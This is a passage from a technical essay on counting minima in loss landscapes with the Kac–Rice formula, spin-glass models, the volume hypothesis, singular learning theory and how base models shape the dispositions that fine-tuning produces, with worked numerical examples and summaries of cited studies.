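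average number = ∫ pₓ(0) × E[ |f″(x)| given f′(x) = 0 ] dx,

where pₓ(0) is the probability density of the slope at x, evaluated at zero.

A sine wave with a random starting phase, f(x) = A sin(x + φ), is a good test of the formula because it always has two stationary points per period. Its slope, A cos(x + φ), has a probability density of 1/(πA) at zero. Wherever the slope is zero, the curvature has size A. Multiplying the density by this size gives 1/π at every x, and integrating over a period of 2π gives 2. Without the factor |f″|, the result would be 2/A, so taller waves would seem to have fewer stationary points. Counting only points with positive curvature gives 1, the number of minima per period.

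With many variables, the gradient replaces the slope and the Hessian, the matrix H of second derivatives, replaces the curvature. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and its determinant is their product. For a loss L with weights θ,

average number of minima = ∫ p_θ(0) × E[ |det H(θ)| × 1(H has no negative eigenvalues) given ∇L(θ) = 0 ] dθ.

The factor 1(…) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so it excludes maxima and saddles. Without it, the formula counts all stationary points.

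According to *High-Dimensional Random Fields and Random Matrix Theory* (2013), researchers long considered the absolute value and the restriction to minima a serious obstacle to using the formula. Omitting the absolute value doesn't work in general. On the sine wave, the minimum would add 1 and the maximum would subtract 1, for a total of zero. According to Pacco, early work on spin glasses, magnetic materials with random interactions between their atoms, could omit it at low energies, where nearly all stationary points are minima. In 2004 Fyodorov found a more general solution by treating the Hessian as a random matrix. The eigenvalues of a large random matrix follow predictable distributions, which makes it possible to calculate the average determinant.

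### Average landscapes and typical ones

The number of minima often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions N, roughly as e^(ΣN), where the rate Σ is called the complexity. A complexity of 0.01 gives about 22,000 minima in 1,000 dimensions and about 10⁴³ in 10,000. A complexity of zero means only that the number grows more slowly than exponentially, so there could be one minimum or N² of them.

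There are two ways to define complexity for a random landscape, depending on whether one takes the average or the logarithm first. With 𝒩 for the number of minima,

annealed complexity = lim (1/N) ln E[𝒩],
quenched complexity = lim (1/N) E[ln 𝒩],

where both limits are for N going to infinity. The annealed version is easier to calculate, and it is never smaller than the quenched one.

The annealed and quenched complexities can differ greatly because a few rare landscapes can dominate the average number of minima. Suppose a landscape in N dimensions has e^(N/2) minima with probability e^(−N/10), and a single minimum otherwise. In 100 dimensions, only one landscape in 22,000 has more than one minimum, but that one has about 5 × 10²¹. The average is about 2 × 10¹⁷, and the annealed complexity is 0.4. The quenched complexity is zero, which correctly describes almost every landscape.

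For fine-tuning, the typical number of minima matters more than the average. The randomness in these calculations comes from the data, but runs that differ only in their seed share one dataset and therefore one loss landscape. The average number of minima over all possible datasets could be enormous even if that landscape has only one.

The annealed complexity is still useful as a bound, because the probability that a landscape has any minima can't exceed the average number of minima. A negative annealed complexity therefore means that large landscapes almost never have minima, but a positive value doesn't establish that they have any.

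Ros, Ben Arous and colleagues (2018), in *Complex energy landscapes in spiked-tensor and simple glassy models*, point out that the annealed calculation gives the typical number in only a few cases. They developed a version of the Kac–Rice method for the quenched complexity, using the identity

ln 𝒩 = lim (𝒩ⁿ − 1)/n, for n going to zero.

Physicists calculate the average of 𝒩ⁿ for whole numbers n, which amounts to counting groups of n stationary points in the same landscape, and extrapolate the result to n = 0. Mathematicians don't accept this extrapolation as a proof. *Geometry of spherical spin glasses* (2026) describes a more rigorous approach that uses only pairs of stationary points. If the average of 𝒩² is close to the square of the average of 𝒩, the number of stationary points can't vary much between landscapes, so the average is typical.

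Fyodorov's 2004 model shows how a landscape can change from many stationary points to few. A particle moves in a smooth bowl with random bumps, so that its energy is (μ/2)|x|² + V(x), where μ is the steepness of the bowl and V is the random part. If J measures how sharply V curves, the annealed complexity of all stationary points is

½(μ²/J² − 1) − ln(μ/J) when μ is less than J, and 0 otherwise.

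At μ = J/2 this is about 0.318, which gives about 10¹³⁸ stationary points in 1,000 dimensions. Once μ reaches J, there are no longer exponentially many, a change physicists call topological trivialization. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, adds a term of the same form to a training loss, though the rest of that loss is not the kind of random function Fyodorov studied.

### The spherical p-spin model

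The standard example of a rugged landscape is the spherical p-spin model. Its state is a list of N numbers σ₁, …, σ_N whose squares add up to N, which is a point on a sphere. For p = 3 the energy is

H(σ) = (1/N) × Σ J_ijk σᵢσⱼσₖ,

where the sum runs over all triples of indices and each J_ijk is an independent random number from a standard bell curve. In general, each term multiplies p of the σ's.

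Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý (2010), in *Random Matrices and complexity of Spin Glasses*, derived an exact expression for the average number of stationary points with k downhill directions:

2√(2/p) × (p − 1)^(N/2) × E[ exp(−N(p − 2)λ²/(2p)) ],

where λ is the (k + 1)th smallest eigenvalue of an N × N random symmetric matrix. Minima have k = 0, so λ is the smallest eigenvalue of all, which approaches −√2 as N grows. Substituting λ² = 2 gives the complexity of minima. To count every stationary point one adds up the expression for all k. Eigenvalues near zero dominate that sum, and for them the exponential factor is close to 1. The results are

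all stationary points: ½ ln(p − 1),
minima: ½ ln(p − 1) − (p − 2)/p.

For p = 3, the complexity is ½ ln 2, or about 0.347, for all stationary points and about 0.013 for minima. In 1,000 dimensions, these values give roughly 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ stationary points and about 560,000 minima. Nearly all stationary points are saddles because a stationary point is a minimum only if all 1,000 of its curvatures are positive.

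The estimate of 560,000 minima is much less reliable than the estimate of 10¹⁵⁰ stationary points, because complexity leaves out factors that grow more slowly than exponentially. These factors can change the number of minima by orders of magnitude, but they hardly matter next to 10¹⁵⁰. For example, the smallest eigenvalue of a random matrix with 1,000 rows is typically near −1.406, not −1.414, and that difference alone multiplies the estimate of minima by about 55. The true average is even larger, because it gives extra weight to matrices whose smallest eigenvalue is higher than −1.406.

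For this model the annealed and quenched complexities agree, as Pacco notes, so typical landscapes also have exponentially many minima. When p = 2, however, there are only two minima. The stationary points are then the eigenvectors of a random matrix, each counted with both signs, so there are 2N of them. The formula for all stationary points correctly gives a complexity of ½ ln 1 = 0.

The minima for p = 3 all have nearly the same energy. In Pacco's units, the lowest energy per dimension is about −1.172, and minima become overwhelmingly unlikely above about −1.155, a difference of 1.5%. Most minima lie at the upper end of this range. Stationary points with higher energies are saddles whose number of downhill directions grows in proportion to N. The minima are also well separated. Auffinger and colleagues found that the energy barrier between the lowest minimum and any other grows at least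 in proportion to N.

### Minima at a given distance from a reference point

Physicists measure how close two states σ and σ′ are by their overlap,

q = (1/N) × Σ σᵢσ′ᵢ.

The overlap between two states on the sphere is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 for identical states and 0 for perpendicular ones. A constrained complexity counts only the minima at a given overlap with a reference point.

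In many dimensions almost all of the sphere is nearly perpendicular to any chosen point. The part at overlap q shrinks roughly as (1 − q²)^(N/2), which adds ½ ln(1 − q²) to the complexity. In the p-spin model with p = 3, if the reference point has nothing to do with the landscape, the constrained complexity of minima is therefore

0.0132 + ½ ln(1 − q²).

This becomes negative when q exceeds about 0.16, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 81 degrees. So even the minimum nearest to a randomly chosen point is almost perpendicular to it, although the landscape has exponentially many minima.

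Ros and colleagues added a term to the p-spin model that lowers the energy of points closer to the reference point, which they call the north pole, and then increased the term's strength r. When the term is proportional to the overlap q with the north pole, the minima start in a band around the equator. As r grows, the band moves north and narrows, and above a critical strength only one minimum remains.

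A reward that is flatter at the equator changes the result. If it is proportional to q², the band can split into three parts, one around the equator and one nearer each pole, before the landscape becomes smooth. If it is proportional to q³ or a higher power, some minima remain around the equator however large r is, because the reward changes neither the slope nor the curvature there. A strong preference for one solution can therefore leave exponentially many bad minima far from it.

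The reference point can also be another minimum, and the constrained complexity then describes how minima cluster. For fine-tuning, the natural reference point would be the base model's weights. Counting minima near those weights would be more relevant than counting them over the whole landscape, but it still would not show which minima training reaches.

### Neural networks as spin glasses

The energy of the p-spin model is a sum of products of p spins, and the output of a deep network can have a similar form. If each unit either passes a signal on or blocks it, each open path from input to output contributes the product of the weights along it, so a network with p layers of weights outputs a sum of products of p weights. In 2015 Choromanska and colleagues used this resemblance to argue that most minima of a large network lie in a narrow band just above the lowest loss. That would explain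 why separate training runs reach similar scores.

To obtain a p-spin model, they had to assume that paths open and close at random, independently of the input and the weights, and that different paths receive independent inputs. Neither assumption holds in a real network, where the same input feeds many paths and the weights determine which ones are open.

Tsironis and Moustakas (2025) object more broadly, in *Landscape Complexity for the Empirical Risk of Generalized Linear Models*, that models taken directly from spin-glass physics are unconvincing descriptions of modern machine learning. They add that models that start from real learning problems cover only a handful of neurons. They still value spin-glass models as the only known way to study the landscape of a modern network as a whole.

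A training loss also differs mathematically from the p-spin energy, which is a Gaussian random function. Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026) note in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* that a training loss is not, because it is a sum over examples. Even if the narrow band existed in real networks, it would describe only their loss, and models with nearly equal scores can still behave differently, as McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies did.

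### How much data removes the spurious minima

More recent work applies the Kac–Rice formula to an actual training loss, where the randomness comes from the data. Most of it concerns generalized linear models, which compute a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x, and pass it through a fixed function. A typical task is to recover a hidden weight vector w* from examples of its output. The most important quantity is α, the number of examples per weight. When α is small, the loss can have many spurious minima, meaning local minima other than the best solution. When α is large enough, the loss resembles the average loss over all possible data, which may have no spurious minima.

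Tsironis and Moustakas extended the calculation to correlated inputs, such as the pixels of an image. They also treated a model that must respond to one dataset and reject another. Their formulas give the annealed complexity of all stationary points at each level of loss, but not a separate count of minima. Tsironis and Moustakas expect most stationary points at low loss to be minima, because those with downhill directions should be exponentially rare there. The formulas contain several nested optimisation problems, and the paper does not use them to derive how much data is needed for spurious minima to disappear.

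Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, did find such a threshold. One of their examples is a form of linear regression that limits the influence of outliers. For a prediction error t, the Tukey loss is

(κ²/6) × [1 − (1 − t²/κ²)³] if |t| is at most κ, and κ²/6 otherwise.

The loss is constant for errors larger than κ, so a few outliers can't dominate the fit. But this flat part also makes several minima possible.

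At the noise level they studied most closely, the threshold is about 5 examples per weight. As the number of examples per weight, α, falls towards 5, the smallest curvature at the minimum falls to zero, and below 5 the equations that describe a single stable minimum have no solution. The value of 5 comes from a heuristic argument and simulations, but Montanari and Saeed proved that once α is large enough, all minima within a fixed distance of the true weights have the same error and loss. Other minima may remain farther away, but with a much higher loss.

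They also ran an experiment very close to the one with a hundred seeds. For each of 30 generated datasets, they ran gradient descent on a model with 200 weights from 30 random starting points and grouped the results that were practically identical. When the amount of data was above the threshold, runs on the same dataset reached the same minimum with high probability, but below it they ended far apart. The model and the algorithm were the same in both cases. Because every run started from random weights, the experiment is closer to training from scratch than to fine-tuning a shared base model.

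Maillard and colleagues studied phase retrieval, a problem from imaging in which instruments record the strength of a signal but lose its sign. The model has to recover a hidden vector θ* from the squares of the measurements x·θ*. For each measurement, the loss is

(y² − y*²)² / (a + y*²), with y = x·θ and y* = x·θ*,

where a is a small constant, 0.01 in their main results. They counted minima by their overlap with θ*. At zero overlap, where a random starting point almost always lies, the landscape changes in stages:

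| Examples per weight | What changes at zero overlap |
|---|---|
| 2.76 | The highest-loss minima acquire a downhill direction towards the solution |
| About 4 | Gradient descent from a random start begins to succeed |
| 4.39 | The lowest-loss minima also acquire a downhill direction |
| 7.49 | The Kac–Rice bound rules out any remaining minima |

The figure of 7.49 is an upper limit on the data needed, because the calculation counts some points that are not minima. It counts a point if only a vanishing fraction of the curvatures are negative and moving straight towards the solution does not lower the loss, so it can include a saddle with a single downhill direction at some other angle. At 6.5 examples per weight, the bound gives a complexity of about 0.007, or about 1,100 apparent minima in 1,000 dimensions. A separate analysis of the Hessian found that these points do have a downhill direction,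 so the spurious minima have already disappeared at that ratio.

Without the condition about moving towards the solution, the complexity at zero overlap stays positive however much data there is, so the calculation would never show that the minima disappear. Closer to the solution, the landscape becomes simple with less data. At an overlap of 0.4, stationary points of every kind vanish above about 4.55 examples per weight.

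Maillard and colleagues tested the theory by running gradient descent with 512 weights. Failed runs stopped at minima whose loss and curvatures closely matched the predictions for the most common kind of minimum. This is good evidence that an annealed calculation can describe the minima that training finds, at least in this problem. The agreement was worse for runs that started with some overlap with the solution. The researchers attribute this partly to the small number of weights and partly to the need for a quenched calculation.

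### Where the assumptions fail for a transformer

All three studies assume that examples outnumber weights, an assumption that fine-tuning often violates. An adapter that trains 131,072 weights for each of 200 matrices has about 26 million trainable weights. A dataset of 10,000 answers with 500 tokens each supplies 5 million predictions, or about 0.2 per trainable weight, and predictions within one answer are far from independent. When trainable weights outnumber the conditions they must meet, the solutions that fit all the data usually form continuous surfaces, so isolated minima are the wrong thing to count.

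Symmetry creates a similar problem even with plenty of data. The Kac–Rice formula assumes that stationary points are isolated, and Pacco warns that symmetries can violate this assumption in neural networks. An adapter's product BA stays the same if B becomes BM and A becomes M⁻¹A for any invertible matrix M. At rank 16, M has 256 free entries, so each minimum belongs to a continuous family of equivalent ones. The loss is flat along this family, so the Hessian's determinant is zero and the formula does not apply. Weight decay removes some of this freedom but still allows M to be any rotation. Counting minima in terms of BA instead of A and B would avoid the problem for adapters, but attention layers have their own symmetries.

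The inputs in these studies are also independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, unlike text. Tsironis and Moustakas allow correlations within each input, but these capture only a small part of text's structure. In phase retrieval and the Tukey example, the answers come from a hidden model of the same form as the one being trained, apart from noise, so with enough data there is one correct solution, up to a sign. Fine-tuning data that leave a disposition unspecified have no such solution, and more examples of the same kind might not supply one.

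The limit of infinitely many dimensions is less of a concern, since language models have billions of weights and theory matched experiment reasonably well with a few hundred. But large models don't always behave like infinite ones. In phase retrieval with some amounts of data, the number of weights needed to approach the limit grows exponentially with training time, so Maillard and colleagues had to hold the overlap fixed during the first part of each run.

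The largest gap is in architecture. The learning problems with known thresholds involve a single weighted sum of the inputs, whereas a transformer has many layers, each transforming the previous layer's output. On completing the thesis in October 2025, Pacco knew of no Kac–Rice calculation even for a fully connected two-layer network with non-linear units and Gaussian data.

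## Why the number of minima is not the number of dispositions

Even a complete Kac–Rice count of a transformer's minima would not give the number of dispositions that fine-tuning produces. Many minima compute the same function, and training runs end at some minima far more often than at others. Training may also never reach most minima, especially when it starts from a trained model and changes the weights only slightly.

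### Copies that behave identically

Reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. Ten units have 10! = 3,628,800 orders, so a minimum with ten different units has that many exact copies in weight space. If the units use tanh, an S-shaped function symmetric about zero, flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit also leaves the network's function unchanged, which raises the number of copies to about 3.7 billion.

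Such copies can account for much of a landscape's complexity. A network with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output has about a million weights, and its hidden units can be ordered in about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways. The natural logarithm of that number, divided by the number of weights, is 0.0059. That is nearly half the complexity of minima in the p-spin model with p = 3, even though the reordered copies all compute the same function.

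Other symmetries produce continuous families of equivalent minima, as in adapters. If a network's units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, multiplying one layer by a positive number α and the next by 1/α leaves the function unchanged, as *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) illustrates.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, found flat directions caused by pixels that were blank in all their validation images of handwritten digits. The weights attached to those pixels could take any value without affecting the results, but they would matter for an image with ink there. A single connected set of minima can therefore contain models that behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, so counting minima can underestimate the number of dispositions as well as overestimate it.

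### Volume and the share of runs

If two regions of low loss have the same shape but one is 1% wider in every direction, the wider one has 1.01^N times the volume in N dimensions. For 31 million weights, that is a factor of about 10^134,000. The p-spin model has roughly e^(0.0132N) minima, and a region 1.4% wider than the rest would have more volume than that many narrower ones combined. If training resembled drawing weights at random until they fit the data, nearly every run could end in that one region, even though the number of regions grows exponentially with N.

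According to the volume hypothesis, training finds solutions that generalise well mainly because they fill much more of weight space than solutions that generalise poorly. "Guess and check" is a direct test in which researchers draw random weights, keep only those that fit the training data, and compare the resulting networks with trained ones.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for individual functions. They trained a network a million times, each time from random weights, to separate even from odd handwritten digits. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of training on small batches of examples. Each run used the same 10,000 training images and continued until the network classified all of them correctly. They counted two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to a set of 100 test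 images, so 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, functions were possible.

Random guessing would almost never fit 10,000 images, so the researchers approximated it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks in the limit of infinite width. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both training and random sampling, and each function's two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The two samples shared 913 functions, which covered 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random draws.

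Finding a few tens of functions does not mean there are a few tens of dispositions. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were roughly independent, as Jordan later did with photographs. Five ambiguous images with independent labels can produce 32 functions, and a larger test set with 50 such images would produce about 10¹⁵. A factor of ten is also small next to 10³⁰ but matters more for rare outcomes, since it could separate a disposition that appears in one run in 1,000 from one that appears in one in 100.

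Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume around individual networks. From the trained weights, they moved in a random direction until the model's output probabilities had changed by a set amount, and recorded the distance r. The volume is

volume = constant × average of rᴺ over all directions.

The longest directions dominate this average, and random sampling almost always misses them, so the plain estimate is typically millions of orders of magnitude too small. Sampling the flatter directions more often improved the estimate. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability that randomly initialised weights would land in the region around the trained model was 1 in 10^360,000,000.

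Scherlis and Belrose also trained image networks with an added penalty for doing well on a set of held-out images. These networks generalised worse and had smaller volumes than ordinary ones, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. They also think the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which training samples weights exactly as Bayesian statistics would, is probably false, because gradient descent shrinks the spread of weights much faster along steep directions than along shallow ones, which distorts the distribution inside each region. They find it more plausible that volume governs which region training reaches. They call these regions basins, in Irving's sense of sets of starting points with the same outcome.

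### Where training and random guessing disagree

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), Peleg and Hein ran guess and check directly and found that the random networks it found generalised worse than trained ones. The method could use at most 32 training examples, because a random labelling of 32 images into two classes is right only once in 4.3 billion tries.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reached 600 examples by using networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. It uses Wang–Landau sampling, which takes a random walk through weight space by flipping a few weights at a time. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. Each visit to a combination raises its estimate, which makes further visits less likely. When the walk visits all combinations about equally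 often, the estimates give the relative number of networks with each combination. The slowest case took 645 hours.

They tested three architectures on two sets of images. On average, SGD beat the typical random solution by about 23 percentage points of test accuracy with 30 training images, 10 points with 300 and 8.5 points with 600. This trend may explain why small experiments found a large advantage for SGD and larger ones did not. But in three of the six combinations of architecture and image set, the gap grew slightly between 300 and 600 images, so the results don't show that the advantage disappears.

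The architecture matters too. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that multiply several matrices together to reconstruct a hidden matrix from a few measurements. It proves that guess and check becomes no better than ignoring the data as the layers get wider. It also proves that, in networks without non-linear units, guess and check approaches perfect generalisation as more layers are added. Gradient descent did well throughout the paper's experiments.

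Volume is therefore a reasonable first estimate of which solutions are common, at least when training starts from random weights and the data are plentiful. The evidence that training and guessing agree is weakest for rare functions, which seldom appear even in a million runs. Most of these tests also compared accuracy on familiar inputs, where copies with different dispositions can look the same.

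### Gradient descent among bad minima

Even exponentially many bad minima need not affect where training ends. *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?* (Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues, 2019) shows this in the spiked matrix-tensor model, where the task is to recover a hidden vector from two sets of noisy measurements. One set is a matrix of products of pairs of the vector's components, with noise variance Δ₂. The other is a tensor of products of p components, with noise variance Δₚ, and it makes the landscape rugged.

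They analysed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, from a random starting point. It finds the hidden vector when Δ₂ is below

[−Δₚ + √(Δₚ² + 4(p − 1)Δₚ)] / (2(p − 1)).

For p = 3 and Δₚ = 1 this threshold is 0.5, so the signal strength 1/Δ₂ must exceed 2. The three cases they examined in detail lie on both sides of it:

| Signal strength 1/Δ₂ | Bad minima | Gradient flow |
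|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | Exponentially many | Fails |
| 2.3 | Exponentially many | Succeeds |
| 2.7 | None | Succeeds |

A random start has almost no overlap with the hidden vector, and gradient flow first descends towards the bad minima with the highest loss. These are the most numerous and the flattest, so a small change makes them unstable. As the signal gets stronger, they are the first to gain a downhill direction, which points towards the hidden vector. Gradient flow approaches such a point, then follows that direction down to the solution. Bad minima with lower loss remain stable at stronger signals, but in high dimensions a random start has practically no chance of leading to one.

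At a signal strength of 2.3, one would expect an enormous variety of outcomes from a Kac–Rice count of the minima, but practically every run reaches the same solution. Maillard and colleagues also found that, in phase retrieval, gradient descent began to succeed before the last bad minima had disappeared. The threshold in the matrix-tensor model comes from physicists' arguments rather than a rigorous proof, but it agrees closely with earlier numerical estimates.

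The runs agree because the data lead them all to one solution. When fine-tuning data leave a disposition unspecified, runs could avoid every bad minimum and learn the task equally well but still differ in disposition.

### Solutions near a reference model

To count only the solutions close to a base model, researchers can use a method that Silvio Franz and Giorgio Parisi introduced in 1995 to study spin glasses. It takes a typical reference solution w₁ and counts the solutions w₂ that have a fixed overlap q with it:

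S(q) = (1/N) × average of ln(number of solutions w₂ at overlap q from w₁).

*Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network* (2025) calls this the Franz–Parisi entropy. Like the quenched complexity, it takes the logarithm before the average. The method counts all configurations that solve the task, or measures their volume if the weights are continuous, so it still works when minima form connected sets.

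For example, if a network has 1,000 weights that are all +1 or −1, an overlap of 0.98 means ten weights differ from the reference. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose those ten. If one choice in 10²⁰ still solves the task, there are about 2,600 solutions at that distance. If only one in 10³⁰ does, there are probably none. *Finding the right path* (2025) uses this kind of calculation to identify isolated solutions, for which S(q) is negative at overlaps just below 1.

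Ingrosso, Pacelli and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical mechanics of transfer learning in fully-connected networks in the proportional limit*, adapted the method to a network that learns one task and then another. Instead of fixing the distance, they added a penalty that works like a spring between the old and new weights. Their central quantity is

f = (1/N₁) × average of ln ∫ exp(−βLₜ − (γ/2)|wₛ − wₜ|²) dμ,

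where N₁ is the number of hidden units, Lₜ is the loss on the new task and β sets how closely the network must fit it. The first-layer weights are wₛ after the old task and wₜ after the new one. The average runs over networks trained on the old task, and the integral over all weights of the new network, weighted by a bell-curve prior μ. At γ = 0 the new network learns from scratch, and at infinite γ its first layer stays frozen. Values in between represent fine-tuning.

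The predictions agreed well with simulations of one-hidden-layer networks. With 800 examples of an old task and 100 of a related new one, a stronger spring steadily improved results on images of handwritten characters. On photographs, the smaller network did best with a spring of intermediate strength. In artificial data where the tasks shared only half their features, freezing the first layer was no better than training from scratch, but moderate fine-tuning helped slightly.

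*Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (2022) had already used a similar construction for networks that learn tasks in sequence, and *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) applies a spring between old and new weights to infinitely wide networks. These theories describe how well a typical network learns the new task, and don't sort the solutions by behaviour. The calculation by Ingrosso and colleagues also assumes replica symmetry, which means all pairs of solutions to the new task are about equally similar. Two separate kinds of copy would violate that assumption, so the theory can't be used to discover them. Most fine-tuning stays near the base model because it takes few or small steps, so the spring is also a simplification.

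Nobody appears to have computed such a count for a language model's alignment training. The closest measurements come from random changes to a model's weights. In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Gan and Isola report that random changes to large pretrained models often improve performance on a particular task, whereas random changes to small models almost never do. When they selected the best of many random changes and combined the resulting models' answers by vote, the results were competitive with standard post-training methods.

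Gröger and colleagues repeated the search on 18 models. They tried 300 random changes at several sizes, kept the 20 that scored best on one set of problems, and tested those on another. They found improved versions of 12 of the 18 models for school mathematics problems. They found no improved versions of any model for the three behaviours with the narrowest regions in weight space.

These searches measure how common good solutions to one task are near the base model. A researcher could extend them by keeping random changes that pass an alignment test and then comparing how the resulting models behave on other inputs. That would give a rough sample of nearby dispositions, though fine-tuning might reach them in different proportions.

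### Why a simpler solution can win

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory explains how the shape of a region affects its share of the probability. Its main quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. Near a minimum, the volume of weights whose loss is within c of the lowest value shrinks roughly as c^λ as c becomes small. For two weights x and y with a loss of x² + y², this volume is proportional to c, so λ = 1. If the loss is only x² and y has no effect, the volume within a fixed range of y is proportional to √c, so λ = ½. A solution with a lower λ constrains the weights less and is simpler in this sense.

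With n training examples, the free energy of a region U around a minimum u is approximately

F(U) = nL(u) + λ ln n,

where L(u) is the average training loss at u. In Bayesian statistics the probability of the region is proportional to e^(−F), so a low loss and a low λ both make it more likely. A simple solution A with a higher loss therefore beats a more accurate but more complex solution B as long as

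n / ln n < (λ_B − λ_A) / (L_A − L_B).

Suppose that A's loss is higher by 0.01 and B's λ is higher by 50. The right-hand side is then 5,000, so A has the larger share until there are about 54,500 examples. The change is abrupt, since both solutions have at least a 5% share only within about 320 examples of that point. If training behaved this way, hundreds of runs on the same data would nearly always produce the same solution, and a small increase in data could switch them all to the other.

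When two dispositions fit the training data equally well, the loss terms cancel and the odds in favour of the simpler one, A, are n^(λ_B − λ_A). With 10,000 examples, a difference of 1 in λ gives odds of 10,000 to 1, and a difference of 0.1 gives about 2.5 to 1. Both dispositions would therefore be common only if they were almost equally simple. The smaller terms that the formula leaves out could then also determine which one is more common.

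Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply this argument to alignment. Even if the training data make the intended behaviour the unique best solution, a model could still learn a simpler shortcut when data are limited. They acknowledge that the theory describes Bayesian inference and that SGD need not find the most probable weights. They cite experiments by Carroll and colleagues in which small transformers first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more complex one with lower loss, as a Bayesian learner would when given more data.

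*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to reinforcement learning. It replaces the loss with regret, the difference between the best achievable average reward and the agent's own, and n becomes the number of attempts the agent learns from. The proof assumes that no attempt can earn more than the best achievable average from its starting position. This holds, for example, when actions have predictable results and the network can represent a perfect strategy.

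They then trained agents to find cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of games and could be anywhere in the other 60%. Agents first moved up or left at random. Many then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on a shortest path, and later learned to go straight to the cheese. Across 25 seeds, the estimated λ averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, while regret fell at each transition.

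The estimates also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 85 in the third stage. Within that stage, λ gradually fell while behaviour barely changed, so training was still moving between representations of the same strategy. In another setting, some seeds skipped the middle stage. Elliott and colleagues consider the exact relationship between their Bayesian theory and SGD an open problem, so the experiment supports the predicted order of stages but not the predicted probabilities.

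The formula leaves out the prior, which is the probability that each region has before the learner sees any data. The prior matters little when there are enough examples, but it can decide the result when there are few. For fine-tuning, a natural prior would concentrate on weights near the base model. The learner could then end up with a complex disposition that the base model already has instead of a simpler one that lies further away.

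## How the base model limits what fine-tuning can produce

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so the base model may largely determine which dispositions fine-tuning can produce. Experiments that repeat only the fine-tuning can't test this, because all their models start from the same base model. Testing it requires repeating the pretraining too, which is so expensive that few researchers have done it.

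### Splitting the variance between two kinds of seed

In a nested experiment, researchers pretrain several base models that differ only in their seed, then fine-tune each one several times with different fine-tuning seeds. A copy's score is

score = overall mean + b + e,

where b is the same for all copies of one base model and e differs from copy to copy. If b has variance σ_b² and e has variance σ_w², then

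share due to the base model = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

Suppose that three base models, each fine-tuned three times, refuse the following percentages of a set of requests. The numbers are made up.

| Base model | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 34 | 46 | 40 |
| B | 46 | 52 | 40 | 46 |
| C | 58 | 46 | 52 | 52 |

Within each row the variance is 36, which is the estimate of σ_w². The three averages also have a variance of 36, but part of that is noise, because each average comes from only three copies and would vary even if the base models were identical. This noise contributes 36/3 = 12, which leaves 24 for σ_b². The base model's share of the total variance is therefore 24/(24 + 36), or 40%. Without the correction it would appear to be 50%.

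Once a developer has chosen a base model, only the variation within a row remains, which in the example lowers the standard deviation from about 7.7 points to 6. Even with a share of 90%, copies of one base model could differ a great deal if the base models differed even more. The share also depends on which base models are in the experiment, and extreme ones inflate it.

### The pretraining seed as a lottery

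Yang and Park could do 278 pretraining runs because they used a small transformer and an artificial world of 5,175 cities. The model trains on seven kinds of geometric statement about the cities, such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two of them. The training data never includes the cities' coordinates, so the model has to form some internal map to predict the statements well. The pretraining seed set the initial weights and the order of the data.

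Each model then learned a new task, which was to give the signed angle between two line segments defined by four cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test examples mixed cities from both groups, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle. Always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Yang and Park set the threshold for real generalisation at 0.205, just above the best score of models whose pretraining had never linked the two groups.

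The 278 models had final pretraining losses within 5% of one another, but their generalisation scores after fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 62 models scored above 0.205, and only 15 reached 0.30. Pretraining loss was a poor predictor of which models would generalise well. Two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the best 15, which is about what chance would produce. Accuracy on new examples of the trained kind was little better as a predictor, since the median model scored 0.89 and many models with high accuracy failed to generalise.

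For the nested part of the experiment, Yang and Park picked seven base models and fine-tuned each with fourteen seeds, which changed only the order of the examples. They had already rated the models based on a single fine-tuning run.

| Rating from a single run | Lowest of 14 scores | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best (0.40 or more) | 0.336 | 0.392 | 0.446 |
| Good (0.30 to 0.40) | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.355 |
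| Borderline (0.205 to 0.30) | 0.169 | 0.228 | 0.347 |
| Borderline | 0.139 | 0.231 | 0.308 |
| Borderline | 0.093 | 0.129 | 0.308 |
| Poor (0.205 or less) | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.098 |
| Poor | 0.066 | 0.084 | 0.098 |

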